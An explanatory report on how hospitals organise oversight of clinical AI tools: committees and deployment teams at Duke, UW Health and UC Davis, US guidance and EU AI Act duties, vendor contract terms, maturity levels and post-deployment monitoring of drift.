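# Organisational models for supervising clinical AI within and across hospitals

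## Clinical AI in hospitals and who is responsible for it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model and whose output can affect a patient's care. Hospitals use it to read scans, estimate which patients will deteriorate, write up consultations and, in a few cases so far, carry out steps in the patient record. Like an infusion pump, such a tool can pass its tests and later go wrong in daily use, so somebody has to watch for faults. Who is responsible for this depends on the country, the kind of tool and, to a surprising degree, the hospital.

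### The kinds of tool and how many hospitals use them

Image-reading tools look for signs of disease in scans and photographs. Some, for example, mark suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. Risk-prediction tools calculate a score from data in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient file. A sepsis alert, for instance, warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Note-drafting tools, or ambient scribes, record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a note for the clinician to correct. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues), the report of a 2025 meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, classes scribes as hybrid tools because the same software may also suggest diagnoses, treatment plans and bills. A scribe that a hospital buys to save typing may therefore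 also influence care.

Agents are the newest kind of clinical AI. An agent plans and carries out a series of actions, whereas a scribe only drafts text. A hypothetical agent working in the patient record might read a discharge plan, order the follow-up blood test and book the appointment. The closest example Angus and colleagues give is a web-based navigator that helps patients schedule appointments according to their concerns. In a 2026 commentary on patient safety, the National Academy of Medicine described health systems as increasingly receptive to autonomous agents but named no hospital that runs one.

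The most recent national figures come from the United States. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to an American Hospital Association survey run between April and October 2025. It found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, with 77% using generative AI, which produces new text or images, and 69% using predictive AI. The most common uses were drafting notes (73%) and predicting the course of inpatients' illness (70%), while 55% of hospitals used AI to help read images. Hospitals with at least one of the sixteen uses listed in the survey reported about nine on average. The list did not include agents, so the survey gives no figure for them.

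The share of US hospitals using generative AI connected to the electronic health record (EHR) grew quickly, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports the 2024 figure. Comparing it with the 77% reported for 2025 overstates the growth, because the 77% is not limited to EHR-connected tools. Adoption is uneven. After adjusting for size, ownership and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in multi-hospital systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI. Customers of Epic, the largest US supplier of health record systems, were about 20 points more likely to use either predictive or generative AI.

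Most of this software comes from outside the hospital. Among hospitals using AI, 88% had tools from third-party developers and 75% had tools from their EHR supplier. About half reported tools of their own, but Richwine and colleagues suspect that many of these are commercial models the hospital has adapted, for example by rewriting a language model's instructions.

Figures on local testing, meaning tests on the hospital's own patients, are a year older and cover only predictive AI. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) reported that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some after installation. Fewer hospitals did this for most or all of their models: 71%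 tested them for accuracy (up from 63% in 2023), 57% tested them for bias (up from 44%), and 58% checked them after installation.

Everson and colleagues used the same 2024 survey and found lower rates for most or all models: 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for monitoring. A third of hospitals did none of the three for most of their models. The most likely reason for the gap is that the percentages have different denominators, since Everson and colleagues counted 1,752 hospitals as users and Chang and colleagues counted 1,587. Both sets of figures are self-reported, usually by the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, and don't measure the quality of the tests. Neither analysis has testing figures for generative AI, which is now the more widespread type.

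### Measuring whether a tool works

Four terms are common in discussions of how well a clinical tool performs. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct. Calibration is how closely the tool's predicted risks match actual outcomes. For example, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk should develop the condition. Drift is a change in patients, data, practice or software that alters how well the tool performs.

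The table shows a sepsis alert in an invented hospital over two periods. The software stays the same, but between the two periods the hospital opens a unit for planned surgery, its inpatients become healthier on average, and sepsis becomes half as common.

| 1,000 invented inpatients in each period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop sepsis | 50 | 25 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the tool flags | 40 | 20 |
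| Patients with sepsis whom the tool misses | 10 | 5 |
| False alerts | 160 | 164 |
| Sensitivity | 40 of 50 = 80% | 20 of 25 = 80% |
| PPV | 40 of 200 = 20% | 20 of 184 = 11% |
| Sepsis cases expected from the tool's risk scores | 50 | 43 |

Sensitivity has not changed, so a hospital that tracked only sensitivity would not notice that the tool has become markedly worse on the wards. Only one alert in nine is now correct, down from one in five, which gives nurses a good reason to start ignoring alerts. The risk scores are also poorly calibrated, adding up to 43 expected cases when only 25 occur. A different kind of drift, such as a change in how the laboratory codes its results, could hide warning signs from the software and lower sensitivity. That would be harder to spot than a rise in false alerts, because a missed patient generates no alert for anyone to question.

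The table also leaves out what happened to the ten patients whom the tool missed in the first period. Suppose a nurse notices that one of them is feverish and confused, calls a doctor, and the patient gets antibiotics in time. This is a near miss, a patient safety event that did not reach or harm the patient. A patient safety event is an act, omission or failure in care that harmed a patient or could have done so. If another of the ten got antibiotics too late and went to intensive care, that event would have caused harm, but the performance figures would count both patients as missed cases.

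### Checking one output and watching many

The nurse in that example caught one error for one patient. Discovering that the tool's alerts have become half as useful is a separate task, and usually other people's responsibility.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a head CT to distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. In the task layer, software analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician then reviews the result, interprets the images and decides what to do, often within minutes. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, a clinical safety officer monitors the software for drift, and a program records the diagnoses for both of them to examine. The paper also counts organisational arrangements as part of this layer, including the time staff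 get to review outputs and the channels between front-line and senior radiologists.

They then divide oversight by what the overseer can change. Real-time oversight corrects or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in one patient's AI-drafted report. Systemic oversight involves reviewing results over days or weeks, then retraining the model, redesigning it or changing how people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces law and contracts; in their example, a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

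The division matters because a single case provides very little information about the tool. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed can correct the report and protect that patient. But she cannot tell from one scan whether the software misses one bleed in twenty, as it perhaps always has, or one in five since the hospital replaced its scanner. To find out, somebody must collect many scans, establish which patients had a bleed and compare the miss rate with an earlier one. A monthly error rate, however, comes too late to help the patient being treated now.

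Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, rather than describing a service already running in a hospital. The boundaries between its roles are less firm than the diagrams suggest, since a radiologist who checks the software's output appears as a user in one passage and as a real-time overseer in another. Their warning about weak oversight still seems sound. People who check AI outputs often miss errors and sometimes introduce their own. An organisation can also make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates only an illusion of control. A hospital runs that risk if its answer to every safety question is that a doctor checks the output. The law mostly settles who is responsible for the tool, but each hospital decides how to divide the work of oversight among its committees and teams.

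### Vendor, regulator and hospital

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, and the manufacturer must obtain clearance. According to Angus and colleagues, the FDA has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, most of them for medical imaging. The FDA will therefore normally have reviewed a head-CT tool before a hospital can buy it.

Much of the AI used in hospitals has not been reviewed by the FDA. Some of the decision-support tools that come with the EHR, including sepsis alerts, have been outside the agency's oversight, and a hospital can often have them turned on at little apparent cost. Scheduling and billing tools need no regulatory review, and oversight of hybrid tools such as scribes is limited. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, attributes part of this gap to the FDA's decision to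 concentrate enforcement on automated technologies that work without a physician in the loop. It adds that the FDA would need a much larger budget to oversee every AI tool in health care. Note drafting, the most common use of AI in US hospitals, is therefore among the uses that regulators examine least, and the hospital may be the first body with any reason to test such tools.

Two private organisations have tried to describe what a hospital should do. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit that clinicians founded and that includes industry members. Joint Commission (2025) announced their partnership in June 2025, and ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* gives 17 September as the date of the resulting guidance. It has seven parts:

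- a governance structure with policies for choosing and overseeing AI tools, and reports to the hospital's board
- patient privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care
- data security
- continuing checks on quality, more frequent for tools closer to patient care
- voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent bodies
- assessment of risks and bias, with tests on local data
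- training for staff

Under this scheme, the hospital should require the vendor to provide data from validation and bias testing, and should then test the tool on its own patients.

The guidance is non-binding and voluntary, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, the Joint Commission had not made following it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill public and private insurers. A voluntary certification scheme followed in June 2026. It certifies organisations but does not validate individual tools, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the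 first health system to earn the certificate.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal weight. US courts hold hospitals and physicians to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect respected guidance to inform that standard. A physician sued by a patient could cite such guidance to argue that the hospital was responsible for testing the tool. A hospital that could not afford the testing would be in a difficult position, although a court might take its resources into account. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of them may lack the resources for an independent bias audit. Palmieri and colleagues also ask whether it makes sense for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI.

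The European Union, by contrast, has written the hospital's duties into law. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system, from the deployer, who uses it, and a hospital is normally a deployer. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms to fall into the Act's high-risk class. The provider of such a system must assess whether it meets the rules, document it and run a quality-management system. If the tool is a medical device, the provider must also comply with the EU's separate device regulation.

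Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as deployer. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that the input data are representative, monitor the system in operation and keep its logs. It must also meet data-protection duties and report serious incidents, and certain deployers must register. Unlike the American guidance, these duties are legally binding, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

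The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date appears to be for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one for AI in products that other EU law already regulates, which would include much diagnostic software. A hospital therefore needs to know how each of its tools is classified to know which deadline applies. Many hospitals will need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite felt ready for the Act's obligations.

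## How a hospital divides the work of oversight

A hospital can meet its oversight duties, whether they come from law or voluntary guidance, only by assigning them to particular people. Someone has to set the rules, someone has to run each tool, and someone else should check that it runs well. Most detailed accounts of how hospitals do this come from large American academic centres describing their own arrangements. These centres are well staffed, so what they can manage may be far from typical.

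### The committee, the two teams and the inventory

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) divides the work among an oversight committee, an oversight team and a deployment team. The paper calls the committee a governance body and the oversight team a governance team. Its advice draws on a workshop and conversations with hospitals, developers and regulators, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy published it in March 2026. Economou directs Duke Health's AI oversight programme, so the advice and the Duke example below are not independent.

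The hospital chooses the committee's members. Hussein, Zink and colleagues found in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) that published recommendations generally call for data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients.

| | Who sits on it | What it receives | What it decides | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
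| Oversight committee | Senior staff from several professions, ideally with patients | The oversight team's findings; reports of serious safety events | The rules for all tools; whether a tool goes into use | Senior hospital leadership |
| Oversight team | Some committee members or other chosen staff, if possible nobody from the deployment team | The deployment team's file on the tool | What the file must prove; whether it does; what to recommend | The oversight committee |
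| Deployment team | The clinical owner, the technical owner and others who install and run the tool | The committee's rules; users' complaints; the vendor's notices | How the tool fits into daily work; how to reduce its risks | The oversight team for review, the committee for approval |

Every deployment team needs two named owners. The clinical owner knows the ward's work and how staff use the tool's output. The technical owner knows the software and its input data. If the hospital built the tool itself, one of the developers would normally be the technical owner.

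Suppose a hospital wants a sepsis alert. The clinical owner might be an emergency physician and the technical owner a data engineer. They write a file that covers the alert's purpose, its known risks by severity and likelihood, and its performance in local tests. The file also contains a monitoring plan with limits that trigger action, a fallback procedure for the ward if the alert goes down, and the names of those responsible for each task. The oversight team reads the file and works out which questions matter for this tool. It may ask for more data or propose changes to the plan, then reports to the committee, which makes the decision.

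The file is much harder to write for a general-purpose language model. A sepsis alert has one use, but when a model answers questions about patient records, staff may ask it for almost anything. Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining the range of uses and testing the model across all of it.

After a tool is installed, some hospitals have the deployment team track its performance and investigate problems, while others give this work to the oversight team. Joyce and colleagues accept either arrangement, provided that everyone knows who has the job and that somebody reassigns it when the holder leaves. They also report that often no one is clearly accountable for an individual tool.

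The committee can only oversee tools it knows about, so a hospital needs an inventory. Joyce and colleagues want it to be searchable and to cover every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and responsible person. The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a coalition that advises the US government on threats to health care. Its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) describes hospitals that searched and found AI they had never assessed. Firmware updates had added it to medical devices, and new decision-support features had been switched on in health record systems. A form filled in at purchase would not have recorded either change, so a hospital also has to search its existing systems from time to time.

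### ABCDS Oversight at Duke Health

Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, runs one of the best-documented oversight services, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The service has been taking on models since January 2021 and managed 52 by 2022, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). That count predates the spread of generative AI in hospitals.

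Registration is compulsory for every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* names three types:

- models that derive their predictions from data, including all machine learning
- formulas or sets of rules that clinicians have agreed on from experience, expert advice or the literature
- tools that apply an accepted standard of care, such as a published clinical guideline

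Much of the software this broad definition covers is not clinical AI. A rule that flags any patient whose kidney function falls by half uses no machine learning, but a mistake in it could harm patients just as a faulty model could. The definition also means staff do not have to decide whether their software is sophisticated enough to count as AI before they register it.

The oversight committee belongs to both the medical school and the health system. Its co-chairs are the school's vice dean for data science and the health system's chief health information officer. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists three subcommittees, whose co-chairs also sit on the main committee:

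- The Regulatory Subcommittee has three co-chairs: the head of regulatory affairs, a university lawyer and the head of the institutional review board (IRB), the body that approves research on people.
- A biostatistician and a physician who directs data science for women's health lead the Evaluation Subcommittee.
- Two physicians with senior posts in clinical informatics lead the Implementation and Monitoring Subcommittee.

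The remaining members include the chief nursing information officer, a nursing professor who works on health equity, a surgeon and an associate dean for innovation. According to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*, the committee and subcommittees follow each model throughout its lifecycle and give feedback to the team that presents it. That team includes a clinical owner and a technical owner, whom Duke calls the "model owner".

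A model must pass checkpoints before general use. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases in the framework. In model development, the team tests the model on past patients, checking clinical performance as well as statistical validity. In silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see or act on its output. This can expose problems such as a broken data feed without putting anyone at risk. It cannot show whether nurses will respond to an alert, so a model also needs a trial in real use before wider use. Duke Health now labels the stages design, selection or development, then testing, demonstration and deployment. The checkpoints apply to software that Duke buys as well as software it builds.

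Duke also has a fast track, and its forms specify what a team must produce. For Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024), the evidence can include a short case for going ahead that covers clinical value, safety, usability, fairness and regulatory status. The team updates the registration, supplies a fact sheet for users, and records any change to the model's inputs, interface, alert threshold or intended use, since such a change could alter the tool's legal classification. The reviewers may require an IRB-approved protocol before they allow clinical use.

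Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (draft, May 2024) covers a later stage. The team presents a current monitoring report showing how the model performs on new patients, how it affects care and how many staff use it. The team also summarises a check on a small, representative group of patients, such as a chart review. On both forms, the team weighs risks against benefits, and the draft mentions hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) alongside false positives and false negatives. Duke had evidently begun to adapt its procedure, designed for prediction models, for generative AI.

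The figure of 52 counts the models under management. A count of the models that the checkpoints delayed, changed or stopped would be better evidence that the reviews have an effect. The reviews may also be too slow. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for automated oversight, contrasts Duke's committee decisions and periodic human reviews with its own continuous checks against fixed limits. A committee that meets monthly could leave a failing tool running for weeks. However, the comparison comes from people promoting a rival design, and Duke's oversight has changed since 2022. Joyce and colleagues describe dashboards there that track the number, severity and type of AI problems, and Duke Health's *News & Events* lists a March 2026 webinar on updates to ABCDS policy.

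### Committees in Wisconsin and California, and a proposed quality unit

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, built its structure from the bottom up. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report that each of the first tools had its own workgroup of doctors, nurses, data scientists and IT staff. The workgroup tested the tool on local patients, looked at results for different demographic groups and arranged the necessary changes to clinical protocols. As the number of tools grew, nobody could see all of them at once or make sure that they met the same standard.

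UW Health therefore put a central committee above the workgroups, which became its sub-committees. Anyone who wants a new tool fills in the basic part of an intake form. If the committee sees merit in the idea, it commissions a sub-committee to complete the form. The tool cannot be approved until the form is complete. The sub-committee continues to meet after installation and monitors the tool for years. The central committee, whose members include a law professor and staff from the diversity office, reports to the clinical and informatics leaders of the university and the health system.

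UW Health's committee has a narrower scope than Duke's. It covers tools that affect clinical care, including forecasts of bed use, but not purely financial models. It also does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if UW Health cannot modify the model and its performance is well known. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. This exemption saves work, but Duke's broader rule seems safer if the hospital has the staff to apply it. Drift can affect even a model that nobody modifies, and a hospital can stop using a tool it cannot repair.

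By 2022 the UW Health structure had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. One of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. Patient numbers then rose, the hospital increased its regular staffing, and managers no longer needed the forecast. Liao and colleagues regard such retirements, along with upgrades to better models, as proof that their monitoring works. These changes do show that someone was paying attention, but it is less certain that the sub-committees would notice a tool that had begun to fail, because Liao and colleagues report no case of a tool being withdrawn for errors or poor performance.

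UC Davis Health in California uses a single committee, led jointly by a chief nursing informatics officer and a chief research informatics officer. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) describes the committee's two rounds of questions. The first round establishes whether the tool serves a defined purpose, has the support of the people it affects and can be measured. The committee examines safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence only in the second round. From March 2021 it evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some subject to a successful pilot. It did not advance one model because the people involved did not agree on it, and it decommissioned another because of doubts about the fairness of its data.

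Most committee members have other jobs. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) instead propose a permanent hospital unit that would monitor and maintain AI tools every day. They base it on the quality-improvement teams that many hospitals already use to reduce infections or delays. The unit would look for unusual changes in performance, trace their causes, keep users informed, and have the model revised or suspended if necessary. Individual departments usually lead quality improvement, but Feng and colleagues want this unit to span them, because no single department has enough statisticians, programmers and data engineers. An existing department of biostatistics or epidemiology could host it, or the hospital could create a department of clinical AI.

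This proposal does not specify who would decide whether to buy a tool. It would fit under a committee like the one in Wisconsin and would do continuously the work that the sub-committees do at their meetings.

### Choices in the design

UC Davis reviews AI tools through one committee, while Duke divides the work by function and UW Health by tool. Bryan Health, another American health system, divides it by type of risk. Joyce and colleagues describe how a central workgroup there first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. If it does, groups for clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics each apply their own 12-question assessment. The central workgroup then combines the answers into one risk profile for the people installing the tool.

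A group for each tool can learn that tool thoroughly, and its members will know the ward where it runs. But American hospitals that use AI reported about nine uses each in the 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues, so a typical hospital copying Wisconsin would need about nine sub-committees. Dividing the work by function or risk keeps the number of groups fixed as tools are added, and a biostatistician who has reviewed thirty models will spot familiar mistakes. For a hospital with only a few tools, one committee that calls in specialists is probably enough. Liao and colleagues similarly doubt that they could have justified a central committee if several tools had not already been in use.

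Hospitals must also choose whether to create a new committee or use an existing one, such as the patient safety committee. The existing committee has authority and experience of investigating harm, and staff know how to reach it. But it may have no one who can judge a prediction model, and much of its work starts after something has gone wrong. A new committee can refuse a tool before it reaches patients, but it adds meetings and some confusion about who handles an incident.

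AI specialists and a hospital's existing processes can share the work of oversight. Bryan Health built its AI reviews into its normal IT process. Duke has a separate AI committee but added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, so specialists join the usual investigation of a flagged event. Duke's arrangement seems better for most hospitals, because a nurse reporting a missed case of sepsis may not know whether software was involved.

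Some hospitals may prefer to put one executive in charge. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) recommend a chief health AI officer in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a society of American surgeons. They worry that if departments buy AI separately, as they have traditionally bought other equipment, nobody will see the hospital's total risk. The officer would vet new tools, run existing ones, monitor their performance and phase out those that perform poorly.

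A single officer can act quickly and cannot blame a committee for a bad decision. But Hashimoto and colleagues would have the same officer run the tools and check them. An executive who has spent two years promoting an AI scribe to the hospital's doctors is badly placed to declare it a failure. Hashimoto and colleagues also recommend a committee of clinicians, AI experts and patients, which could check the tools independently if it has the power to overrule the officer. Duke and UC Davis avoid relying on one person by having two co-chairs with different backgrounds.

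Joyce and colleagues advise keeping the oversight team separate from the deployment team because the people who chose a tool and persuaded colleagues to use it have a reason to see it succeed. They may read an ambiguous result generously or delay telling the committee about a bad month. An outsider has less to lose by asking awkward questions.

Separation has drawbacks, however. The people who run a tool know it best, and an overseer who has never seen its alerts on a busy ward can miss important problems. Small hospitals may have only one person able to do either job. Joyce and colleagues therefore add "if possible" to their advice, and note that some health systems also put oversight staff on the deployment team. They present separation as good practice but do not cite a comparison of hospitals with and without it. A hospital too small for two teams could still bar the person who proposes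 a tool from approving it.

### Tools that the hospital buys

Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to have an internal technical owner even for tools bought from a vendor, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT department. This need is easy to overlook because the vendor's engineers understand the software far better than anyone in the hospital, but they do not see the whole local system. If the laboratory renames a test and the sepsis alert stops receiving the results, the vendor may have no way to know. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 framework for heart-disease tools, likewise leaves responsibility for local approval and oversight with the hospital, which should keep its own record of the version it runs.

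The hospital also has to agree with the vendor on who monitors the tool. Feng and colleagues discuss three possibilities. If the vendor does all the monitoring, it can draw on data from many hospitals and spare each of them the work, but it is judging its own product. If the hospital does it all, it can choose the measures that matter to its patients but cannot compare its results with those of other hospitals. Feng and colleagues expect most hospitals and vendors to share the work. The hospital would make local adjustments, and the vendor would make larger changes that require data from several sites.

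Sharing only works if the vendor has to pass on information. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, advises hospitals to request validation data, known failure modes and any groups of patients for whom the tool is less accurate. The Health Sector Coordinating Council goes further and lists terms to put in the contract, among them:

- notice before every change, for example 30 days for routine updates and 72 hours for security patches
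- detailed release notes and records of the vendor's own tests
- a trial of the new version in a test environment before it reaches patients
- the right to delay or refuse an update, and help with returning to the previous version
- notice when performance declines or when the vendor changes the model's design, its training data or its own suppliers
- rights to audit security, data flows and the vendor's governance of its AI
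- no restriction on reporting safety events to regulators

Without the first of these terms, a vendor could lower the threshold of a sepsis alert overnight and double the number of alerts. The hospital might then spend a fortnight looking for a change in its patients to explain the increase. With 30 days' notice, the technical owner could run the new version beside the old one and warn the ward, or refuse the update.

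The hospital also needs logs of what the software did and when. The council includes logging among the points to check before choosing a vendor. A vendor can keep excellent logs but be slow to share them, so the contract should also specify what the logs contain, how long the vendor stores them and how soon the hospital can have them. The useful entries for an investigation are the data the tool received, its output, the version running at the time and what the user did next. European hospitals have another reason to settle these terms, because the EU AI Act will require them to keep logs of high-risk systems.

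A hospital that has the right to refuse an update needs someone who can judge it. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that failing to apply a necessary update, or to withdraw a tool that performs badly, could count as negligence. They add that vendors may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to move liability onto the hospital. The council also complains of one-sided contracts. A large health system may be able to negotiate such terms away, but a hospital with 60 beds will more often have to accept the contract as offered.

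### Staff, cost and hospitals without the expertise

Hussein and colleagues tried to adapt the advice to hospitals with different resources. They reviewed published frameworks for introducing AI in health care (35 according to their abstract, 29 according to their results) and found that most assumed a large academic centre with many specialists. By their count, only six of the 29 covered the independent evaluation and selection of outside products, even though hospitals buy much of their AI. They used the recommendations to build a maturity model with five levels, which a hospital can use to rate itself.

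| Level | Who oversees AI | How the hospital monitors it | Staff and systems it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Existing leaders, with no AI committee | Responds to users' reports | Basic IT, clinicians comfortable with technology, vendor support |
| 2. Defined | A basic committee of clinical and IT staff | Regular reviews with simple measures | An IT department, clinical informatics, quality improvement and contract staff |
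| 3. Established | A committee from several professions with defined roles | Set measures, with limits that trigger action | Data scientists, a central data warehouse, staff dedicated to AI |
| 4. Advanced | An executive AI officer and specialised subcommittees | Real-time checks with automatic alerts | AI research teams, an ethics committee, advanced computing |
| 5. Leading | A centre of excellence that influences other hospitals | Attempts to predict problems | A dedicated institute and leading research staff |

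The model covers seven areas, from organisational structure and the choice of a clinical problem to monitoring, and a hospital's overall level is that of its weakest area. A hospital with an excellent committee and thorough local tests remains at Level 2 if it does not monitor its tools after installation. This rule is strict but sensible, because tests before installation cannot detect what changes afterwards. A department can score itself separately, so radiology might reach Level 4 in a hospital that is otherwise at Level 2.

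The levels are less clear about the minimum for a hospital that already uses AI. Hussein and colleagues call Level 2 the ideal minimum in their table, but elsewhere they associate live use of a tool with Level 3, which requires a committee with decision rights, tests on subgroups of patients and live monitoring. The difference matters for small hospitals because Level 3, their target for community and regional health systems, also calls for a data science team, which a small hospital is unlikely to have. Many small hospitals probably sit at Level 1 or 2 and run some of the same kinds of tools as Duke.

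Few figures are available on how much work oversight takes. At UC Davis, a central team of data scientists and biostatisticians further examined 11 of the 14 approved models, so a committee without such a team would have lacked expert advice on most of its approvals. A full review at Bryan Health involves 60 questions, in five sets of 12, before installation. Liao and colleagues and Williams and colleagues describe who takes part but not how many hours they spend or what their time costs, so a hospital planning its own committee cannot base a budget on either account.

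Smaller hospitals can do less oversight and still make it useful. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests a short set of basic questions for small and rural hospitals and keeps its full assessment for high-risk tools in large organisations. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend partnerships with specialty societies, insurers and other health systems, and shared services could take over some of the technical work. A hospital would still need its own clinical owner, because somebody on site has to know how the staff use the tool.

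### Whether these structures help patients

The figures from Duke, UW Health and UC Davis count tools that committees managed, approved or retired. They do not measure whether fewer patients died, waited too long for treatment or received a wrong diagnosis. The fairness case at UC Davis is evidence that a committee can stop a tool, but Williams and colleagues do not report whether the model had harmed anyone. Hussein and colleagues' ladder is made of recommendations, so a hospital at Level 4 follows more of the published advice than one at Level 2, but its patients are not necessarily safer.

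In 2022 Feng and colleagues found very few studies of whether continuous monitoring and maintenance of medical AI work, and most of those used simulated data or a single private dataset. Lin, Parrish and colleagues, who are members of the Duke group, wrote in their 2025 review *Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support* that hospitals and regulators were still working out the best practices. The case for oversight committees therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on experience with other hospital risks. These are decent grounds for having a committee, since an unmonitored tool can go wrong unnoticed, but they cannot show whether Duke's subcommittees protect patients better than a single committee would.

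A direct test would be difficult because hospitals with elaborate oversight also tend to have more specialists, better data and more money, any of which could improve their results. A hospital group could avoid this problem by introducing the same oversight team at its sites in random order, then comparing how long faulty tools stayed in use and how many patients they affected. It would have to look equally hard for faults at sites still waiting for a team, because otherwise the sites with better oversight would appear to have more failures.

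## How a hospital monitors AI tools in use

The file that a deployment team writes before installation includes a monitoring plan, which somebody must carry out for as long as the tool runs. Continuous monitoring of deployed health algorithms is called algorithmovigilance. Peter Embi, now a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, proposed the term in 2021 by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines. In a presentation to a US government advisory committee, Embi (2024) defined it broadly, so that it also covers understanding and preventing the harm that algorithms cause.

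As *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains, routine use shows a medicine's safety in a larger and more representative population than pre-approval trials do, and the same is true of an AI tool. Unlike a tablet, whose composition stays the same, an AI tool can suddenly behave differently after a software update or the introduction of a new laboratory code.

Practice is well behind the theory. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used ad hoc methods. One senior informatics physician recalled that their centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then started with yearly checks. Vendors often have no plan for monitoring either. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a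 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

### From a log entry to a named person

For a sepsis alert, the routine might run as follows:

1. Each time the tool runs, the system logs the input, the output, the software version and the clinician's response, such as ordering antibiotics or dismissing the alert.
2. Every day or week, a program turns the log into measures, such as the share of runs with a missing blood test or the share of alerts that staff dismissed.
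3. The program compares each measure with a threshold that the hospital set in advance.
4. If a measure crosses its threshold, the program sends an alert to a named person, who checks whether the problem is real.

Suppose the laboratory renames its lactate test. The share of the sepsis tool's runs without a lactate result jumps from 8% to 70%, above the 15% threshold, and the technical owner gets a message that evening. Without the log, the hospital might not notice the problem until the tool missed a patient's sepsis.

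Stanford Health Care in California sorts its monitoring measures by purpose into three groups, according to *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025). System integrity measures show whether the software is running and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have disrupted it. Performance measures show whether it stays accurate as medical practice changes, and impact measures show whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each measure, the monitoring plan specifies when someone reviews it, who must act if it changes and what that person should do.

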